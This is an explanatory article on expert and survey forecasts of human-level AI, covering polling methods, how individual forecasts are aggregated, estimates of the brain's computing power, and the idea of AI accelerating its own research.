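# Expert forecasts of human-level AI, and the claim that AI's first task should be to design better AI

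## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are collected

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do what people can do. Pollsters have asked AI researchers this question since the 1970s, and the resulting forecast is that machines will probably match human abilities within a few decades. This forecast often appears with advice that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, which is that the first task people give a sufficiently capable machine should be to design a better one. Writers often put the forecast at "twenty to forty years". In several well-known polls, that is the time between the survey date and the year by which human-level AI is given even odds of arriving.

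Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to judge without considering the advice that AI should first design better AI, because the date depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. If machines learn to do AI research well before they learn to perform surgery or wire a house, they could then work on automating those tasks, and machines would match people at everything sooner than the pace of human research suggests. If AI research is among the last things machines master, they will have little left to speed up.

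Forecasters disagree about whether machines will take over AI research before most other work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think they may well do so, since AI research is mostly digital, has clear measures of success, and happens inside companies that know their own workflows better than anyone else's. But when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to name an occupation that machines would take over late, they most often named one in computer and mathematical work. The blogger Scott Alexander leaves the question open in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives even odds by 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and calls the speed of AI's self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

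### What counts as human-level

"Matching the human brain" can mean at least three things. The first is equal computing power, where a machine performs as many elementary operations per second as a brain is estimated to perform. A computer could meet this hardware standard without having any program that used the speed well. The second is equal performance on tasks, regardless of how the machine works internally. The third is the ability to replace workers in every occupation.

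The best-known surveys ask about tasks and occupations. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four rounds of its survey since 2016, and its two main milestones recur throughout the literature. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, with no human help, can do every single task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions set aside work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concern feasibility. A hospital that keeps its human surgeons because patients prefer them does not delay either milestone, so long as a better and cheaper machine surgeon is possible. (The Oxford poll of 2012–2013 also used the name HLMI, for a less demanding standard.)

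Respondents put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they point to differences in the questions beyond the definitions. People who answered about HLMI were told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. People who answered about FAOL were instead asked first to consider four particular jobs and then to think of one that machines would take over late. The HLMI instruction does not specify how much AI will help science, so each respondent had to decide that for themselves.

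Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more popular term but the less settled one. It roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work at a human level, but each forecasting group sets its own threshold. Alexander uses 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, requires four conditions, one of which covers robotics. In an online poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the 103 researchers who replied thought such a system already existed. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but it illustrates how much the definition can affect estimates of when AGI arrives.

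A system that could do any desk job, from bookkeeping to programming, but could not control a robot well enough to wire a new house would be AGI by Alexander's definition. It would not meet the definition of HLMI, because wiring a house is a task, or of FAOL, because electrician is an occupation. It would also fail the Metaculus test, which includes a robotics condition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that condition as too strict for anyone who cares mainly about remote work or scientific research. The same review also finds the test too lax, because none of its four conditions covers long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight. A system could therefore pass the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may give dates twenty years apart only because they are using different definitions.

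### Whom to ask

For the 2023 round of their survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15% of those with working addresses) replied. The invitation vaguely described the topic as the future of AI progress, so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part. The team also offered each participant $50, after a pilot in which the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate.

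These precautions reduce bias but don't remove it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method infers that a perfectly representative sample would give a somewhat earlier date. The choice of venues biases the sample in the same direction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the December 2024 round, reports the survey team's view that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at such venues.

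Company researchers and academics have different expectations of AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes academic caution to the "AI winters", periods when overpromising had given AI researchers a bad name. Company staff also differ from the public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

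No group of forecasters is clearly the most reliable. Company insiders see the next generation of systems first, but they stand to gain money and reputation from fast progress. Academics have less at stake in any one company, but publishing papers on one kind of algorithm does little to prepare them to predict a whole field. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to an event with no precedent. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and high-performing forecasters, so readers can at least compare the groups on the same questions.

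### From three answers to a curve

Hardly anyone has a single year in mind, so AI Impacts asks each person for three points on a curve of probability against time. It does so in two ways and assigns people to them at random. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent names the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Under the fixed-years framing, the respondent gets the years and supplies the probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For most other milestones the last figure is 50. The 40 slipped in by mistake in an early round, and the team has kept it so that rounds stay comparable.)

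The two framings produce different forecasts, which implies that people don't have a definite probability curve in mind. In 2023 the fixed-years group reached even odds of HLMI at 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group at 17. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The published date is therefore a compromise between two quite different sets of answers, which is a reason not to read much into a shift of two or three years.

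To combine the two framings, the analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This gives a smooth curve of probability over time that starts at zero today and rises towards certainty, with two adjustable numbers that control its shape and timescale. The analysts choose the two numbers that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is a probability the respondent gave and p̂ᵢ is the curve's value for the same year.

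A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through all three points a respondent gives. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In one case, a respondent had given 90% at 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. However, the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points.

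### Combining the curves

How the analysts merge the curves matters much more. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, F(t) = (1/N) ΣFᵢ(t), where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone by year t and N is the number of respondents. The 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. An equally natural method is to take each respondent's own 50% year and report the median. The two methods can give different years, as a small invented survey shows.

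Three people answer in 2025 under the fixed-probabilities framing. Straight lines, rather than gamma curves, connect each person's points here, starting from zero probability in 2025, so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability by 2045 | Probability by 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 88% |
| Boris | 10 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 59% |
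| Clara | 100 | 200 | 500 | 2% | 3% |
| Average | | | | 41% | 50% |

The individual 50% years are 2035, 2045 and 2225, so the median is 2045. But the averaged curve is only at 41% in 2045 and does not reach 50% until 2054. Clara adds almost nothing to the average in this century, and Anna is only 70% sure by 2045, which is too little to make up for Clara. The averaged curve can also reach 50% before the median year. If Anna had been 95% sure by 2045 and Clara 20%, the average for that year would have been 55%, so the curve would have reached 50% before 2045.

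Averaging the years is worse. In the example it gives about 2102, which is decades from any of the three answers. If Clara changes her answer to "never", the median stays at 2045 and the averaged curve moves one year later, to 2055, but the average of the years becomes infinite. Real surveys contain answers like Clara's. For the raw 2023 replies on FAOL, Adamczewski reports that the median time to a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

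Neither the averaged curve nor the median is clearly better. Adamczewski prefers the median, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". He is much more confident that nobody should reduce the result to a single year. The invented survey supports this, since neither 2045 nor 2054 shows that Anna's and Clara's forecasts are 190 years apart. A 50% year is the year by which the combined curve gives the event an even chance of having happened, not the year in which experts expect it. The same curve can also give a real chance of the event happening within five years, and another of it happening after everyone in the sample has died.

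### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. People may still direct the research while AI systems do a growing share of it, or, at the other extreme, each system may produce its successor without help. The vagueness of the term probably explains some odd poll results. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents thought that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, but the poll's wording required only reduced human involvement.

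Recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a sharp acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. But machines could also go on designing their successors at a steady or even slowing pace if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if experiments and training runs take as long as ever. Chan and colleagues also single out a software-driven explosion, in which the acceleration comes entirely from better algorithms, code and data. Developers can use an improved program in further research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

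AI Impacts also asks about the explosion, in terms of technology as a whole. One question describes a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI systems do nearly all research and development. Two others concern the first two years and the first thirty years after HLMI, so they place the speed-up after HLMI arrives. On Chan and colleagues' account, the speed-up could begin earlier, as soon as machines do enough of the work in AI research, and would then help determine when HLMI arrives. Respondents who take that possibility seriously have presumably already included it in their HLMI dates, but the survey has no question that would show how much it changed them.

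## Computing power as a measure of the human brain

Some forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive using computing power rather than polls. They estimate how many operations per second a brain performs and how quickly computing is getting cheaper, then calculate the year in which a machine of that speed will become affordable. The price of computing has fallen fairly regularly, but estimates of the brain's speed are much less certain.

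Recent estimates of the brain's computing power usually use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Older estimates use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but estimates for the brain differ by so many powers of ten that the distinction hardly matters here.

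### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a part of the nervous system whose job he could already program. Besides sensing light, the retina picks out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain roughly ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore costs

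1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. By volume, the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

The retina may do more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that some newer neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher figures, though he treats them as weak evidence. The multiplication by 100,000 is a bigger concern, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain computes as much as a cubic centimetre of retina. Scaling by number of neurons instead, using Moravec's own figures of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹².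 In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that he scaled by volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. This is sensible if bigger neurons compute more, but the retinal data can't show whether they do.

Moravec tested his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Kasparov and the machine were nearly equal, so Moravec's figure fits the result if Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible, but he had no independent way to measure it. If the true fraction were one in three thousand, the same match would imply a brain a hundred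 times faster than he estimated, so I would not give the test much weight.

Moravec's estimate had already grown by then. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10¹³, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it was 10¹⁴, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. (This is Moravec's recollection in 2004. Carlsmith finds 10¹⁴ already in the 1988 book.) The Apollo-style project never happened, so the ten-year forecast was never tested. Between the two later forecasts, the estimate rose tenfold but the date changed little, because computing prices had begun to fall faster.

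### Counting synapses

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts connections. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. An estimate of this kind gives each arriving spike a cost in operations and multiplies:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he also estimated that a more detailed simulation would take 10¹⁹, assuming 100 events a second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per event. The physicist Max Tegmark, in a 2017 estimate that Carlsmith quotes,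 assumed more synapses but only about one spike a second, and arrived at 10¹⁵.

| Inputs | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's detailed simulation | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 10² | 10³ | 10¹⁹ |
| The same, ten times the synapses | 10¹¹ | 10⁴ | 10² | 10³ | 10²⁰ |
| The same, a tenth of the firing rate | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
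| The same, one operation per spike | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 10² | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark | 10¹¹ | 10⁴ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Some inputs are much better known than others. Anatomists have a fairly good count of the neurons, about 86 billion. Published synapse totals mostly fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Assumed firing rates range from one spike a second to 100 or more, and Carlsmith thinks many authors set them too high. The number of operations per spike is largely an assumption, because it depends on how much of the cell's chemistry matters to its computing.

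If the last three inputs each have a typical error of a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50 in either direction. The many published estimates don't agree closely enough to narrow this range. Carlsmith lists nine simple synapse counts, which range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and points out that they share a method, so all nine are wrong if a spike through a synapse is the wrong thing to count.

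Kurzweil argued that even errors of several powers of ten shift the date by relatively few years. In his data, computing speed per dollar was doubling about every year, and at that rate a tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 years. He expected $1,000 to buy a computer as fast as one brain around 2023. That date was about six years earlier than it would otherwise have been, because he assumed that machines would do brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost. Errors shift the date more when progress is slower. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that a tenfold gain in processing power per dollar took between 3.7 and 6.4 years, depending on which computers they looked at. At those rates, the gap between Tegmark's 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁹ amounts to 15 to 26 years, which is as long as the time spans of many of the forecasts.

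### How much detail a copy of the brain needs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford, were studying a particular route to a thinking machine. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model of its parts, and running the model so that it behaves as the original would. Engineers would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence, only what the parts are and how each responds to its neighbours. The cost of running the copy depends on how small the parts are, and Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. Five of them show the spread:

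| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million, commodity computers | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Currents, voltages and ion channels within cells | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The above, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
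| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at the rates seen at the time. The figure for individual spikes seems to contain an error, because its inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. Carlsmith noticed the same inconsistency. Correcting it would delay both dates by roughly four to six years, a small change compared with the effect of moving up or down a level.

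A modeller can safely use a level that needs less computing power if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the finer details left out don't affect behaviour at the larger scale. To emulate an old computer, for example, a programmer can track its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't affect the logic. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation, because small eddies change the large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has it, or at what scale. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, invited specialists generally favoured the three levels from individual spikes to metabolites, whose computing requirements span seven powers of ten. Two participants thought less detail might do, and two thought that early emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes.

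These are also estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain. A machine could do a brain's work without reproducing its cells, as Deep Blue played chess without reproducing Kasparov's brain, and it might then need far less computing power.

### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith therefore asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by some method, not necessarily the brain's own. He compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge gives a number that is enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of evidence.

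Carlsmith puts most weight on estimates from the brain's mechanisms, such as the synapse counts, and finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Several experts were sympathetic to that range and others were more sceptical. Carlsmith judged the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. He gives less weight to scaling up from a region whose function machines can imitate, as Moravec did, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and it is unclear what the visual cortex does. He takes the visual cortex only as weak evidence that the range is not much too low.

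The brain's energy use limits how much computing it can do. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and a brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculates, in a figure Carlsmith cites, that this allows at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more computing than such limits suggest, though he does not think the argument is conclusive. The energy that nerve impulses use implies a much lower limit. *Brain limits*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, estimates that moving an impulse about a millimetre along a nerve fibre takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps a second. This limits how many signals the brain can send, but it doesn't settle how many FLOPs a computer needs to imitate the effect of each one.

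The fourth kind of evidence is communication, or how fast the brain moves information between its parts. AI Impacts compared this speed in brains and computers and, assuming that both have the same ratio of communication to calculation, estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not vetted that figure.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training who consulted experts, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. The experts also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some start from simple models of neurons that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a model can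 leave it out. Neuroscientists don't yet have much evidence of either kind, so much of the disagreement over the number comes from these different starting points.

### When the machines are already fast enough

By 2020, computers had overtaken the lower estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith says the V100, a chip then widely used for AI, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. One chip matched Moravec's figure for a brain, and ten matched Carlsmith's central estimate. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

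| Estimate | Operations per second | Fugaku's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 4,000 times |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 400 times |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 times |
| Kurzweil's detailed simulation, 2005 | 10¹⁹ | 1/25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, currents and voltages | 10²² | 1/25,000 |

The supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that this speed was probably enough to match the human brain, but no computer in 2008 or 2020 could do what people do.

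The estimates may be too low, and the brain may need something nearer 10²² than 10¹⁵. The failure is some evidence for this, but not much, because a computer without a suitable program would fail at any speed. Moravec's explanation was that AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. That was a fair account of the situation in 1998, but it explains less once a $10,000 chip reaches his figure. The remaining explanation is that people had the hardware before they had the software. I can reconcile Carlsmith's central estimate with the record only if this is the main explanation.

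If the program came late, that would also change how AI arrives. An essay from the Foresight Institute contrasts AI that improves gradually as processing power grows with AI whose missing ingredient is found when processing power is already cheap and plentiful. The second case is a hardware overhang. If Carlsmith's central figure is right and memory is no obstacle, someone who found the program in 2020 could have run about 400 copies at human speed on Fugaku alone.

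Besides computing fast enough, a machine has to store the brain's information and move it quickly enough to keep its processors busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

### From running a brain to training one

Modern AI developers mostly train their software instead of writing it by hand. They run a system repeatedly on examples and adjust it each time, which takes far more computing than using it once. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, trained on about five million games. Moravec had similarly expected that large computers at the factory would do the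 learning and cheap robots would receive copies of the result.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast on this difference. She used his analysis of the brain, along with other estimates and assumptions, to forecast when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. Moravec and Kurzweil derived their dates directly from the brain figure, whereas Cotra used it as one input to an estimate of what training would require.

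Even with the brain estimate fixed, the computation needed for training depends heavily on the other inputs, as a simple calculation (not Cotra's own) shows. Suppose a system runs at the estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and learns as efficiently as a person, from 30 years of experience, or about 10⁹ seconds. Training takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations, which Fugaku could perform in about a month at full speed. If the system needs a million times as much experience, training takes 10³⁰ operations and Fugaku would need about 80,000 years.

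Including training in an estimate of computing power accounts for part of the software problem, since training uses computing power and data to produce programs that nobody would know how to write. But the estimate is only as good as its assumption about what a given amount of training will produce. Carlsmith calls that question centrally important and leaves it open.

### Does hardware set the pace?

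Moravec's best argument that progress in AI depends on computing power comes from the field's history. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew about a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers, short of money and sharing it among more groups, went on using machines of about 1 MIPS, and progress was disappointing. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess also supports the argument, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the three decades before 1990, and chess programs kept improving. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

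The computer scientist John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had argued that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson objected to the idea that progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If it does, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? The chess evidence is also less general than it looks. A chess program plays better when it searches more positions, so its makers could turn speed into skill almost directly. A faster machine may not help with a task that nobody knows how to program or train. Still, Moravec was right that learning methods need computing power. In his account, trainable text-reading programs appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS, after years of hand-built ones.

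Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since scanners were improving exponentially and models followed soon after the data, so he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he shows software will advance quickly in some sense, but never measures the advance in years or compares it with the hardware, so he does not establish that the two will arrive together.

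The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that researchers can have enough computing power to simulate a nervous system and still be far from knowing how to do it. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computing power is hardly the obstacle to simulating so few cells. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers still did not know enough about what its neurons do.

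## The Oxford poll of 2012–2013

Pollsters ask AI researchers when computers will be able to do human work, because forecasts of computer speed don't answer that question. Müller and Bostrom ran one such poll from Oxford University between November 2012 and May 2013, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040.

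### Four groups and one definition

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups:

- People who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most did theoretical work, and many doubted that AI would progress easily.
- People who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. Most of these people did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to building general intelligence.
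- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

The pollsters emailed each person a personal link and up to two reminders, except the Greek members, whom they could reach only through a mailing list. Several people belonged to more than one group. They answered once, and their answers counted in each group, so the 170 replies come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

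Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the questionnaire as a machine that could do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "human-level" because it provokes resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would associate the poll with particular camps.

This standard is much lower than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, where machines must do every task more cheaply than people. A machine that could do every job except surgery and electrical work would count as HLMI in the Oxford poll, even if it cost more than the workers it replaced. "Most" is also ambiguous, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether it meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. Machines that could do only a few very common jobs could replace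 a large share of the workforce without being able to do most professions.

Before asking for dates, the questionnaire asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would involve. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%). In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. Although 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", only 4.1% answered "never" when asked for a 50% year, so apparently some who ticked that option still gave a date.

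### The dates

Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and then give the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". These are the median answers:

| Group | Asked | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Years from poll to 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | Nov 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 36 |
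| AGI conferences | Dec 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 28 |
| Greek association | Apr 2013 | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 37 |
| Most-cited authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 37 |
| All | 2012–2013 | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 27–28 |

Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as a 50% chance by 2040–2050, which covers both the overall median and the later group medians. That was 27 years (2040 − 2013) to 38 years (2050 − 2012) away. Using the date each group answered narrows the range to 28 to 37 years. The year for a 90% chance, 2075, was 62 or 63 years away.

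The mean answer for the 50% year was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people chose years in the distant future.

Two people answered "never" for the 10% year, seven for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, apparently including the medians. This makes little difference to the 50% year, but the full sample's 90% year may well be later than the published 2075. That figure is the median of the 142 answers that named a year. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of all 170 answers falls at about the 60th percentile of those 142.

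### What would happen after HLMI

Respondents also answered two questions that assumed HLMI would exist at some point. In one, they estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom call such machines superintelligent. In the other, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives medians for superintelligence and means for the effects, with the two good outcomes combined into one figure and the two bad outcomes into another.

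| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 53% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% | 61% | 20% | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 60% | 19% | 21% | 8% |
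| All | 10% | 75% | 52% | 17% | 31% | 18% |

The paper's abstract reports that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fairly describes the AGI group's view, but the most-cited authors gave superintelligence within 30 years only even odds. The groups also disagreed about the chance of a bad outcome, which the abstract gives as "one in three". The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put it at about one in five.

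The superintelligence question measures belief in rapid self-improvement only indirectly. Müller and Bostrom discuss an intelligence explosion in their introduction, but they did not ask respondents what would cause superintelligence. Human researchers might achieve it in 30 years through ordinary progress in hardware and software, so a respondent could answer 75% without expecting machines to design their successors.

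The two-year answer is better evidence, since human researchers would probably struggle to make that leap so quickly without help from machines. But they might do it by running the first HLMI program on far more hardware. As in the AI Impacts surveys, nobody asked respondents how much their HLMI dates already allowed for machines speeding up AI research.

### Did the sample move the date?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh thought the sample was skewed towards early dates. His paper *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. The AGI group also had the highest response rate. It received 20% of the invitations and supplied 42% of the answers, whereas the Greek association received 46% and supplied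 15%.

Including the AGI group moved the poll's 50% year about eight to ten years earlier. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. A pooled median must lie between the lowest and highest group medians, so without the AGI group the poll would have given a year between 2048 and 2050. The AGI group hardly affected the 10% year, since all four groups gave a year between 2020 and 2024.

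Earlier forecasts aren't necessarily less accurate. In a different set of data, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that AGI researchers' predictions are roughly two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, but it cannot rule out that AGI researchers know more about the subject. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, but those who do are also more likely to notice if it is close.

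Comparing the groups also can't reveal a bias within each group. People who think HLMI is remote or confused may not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

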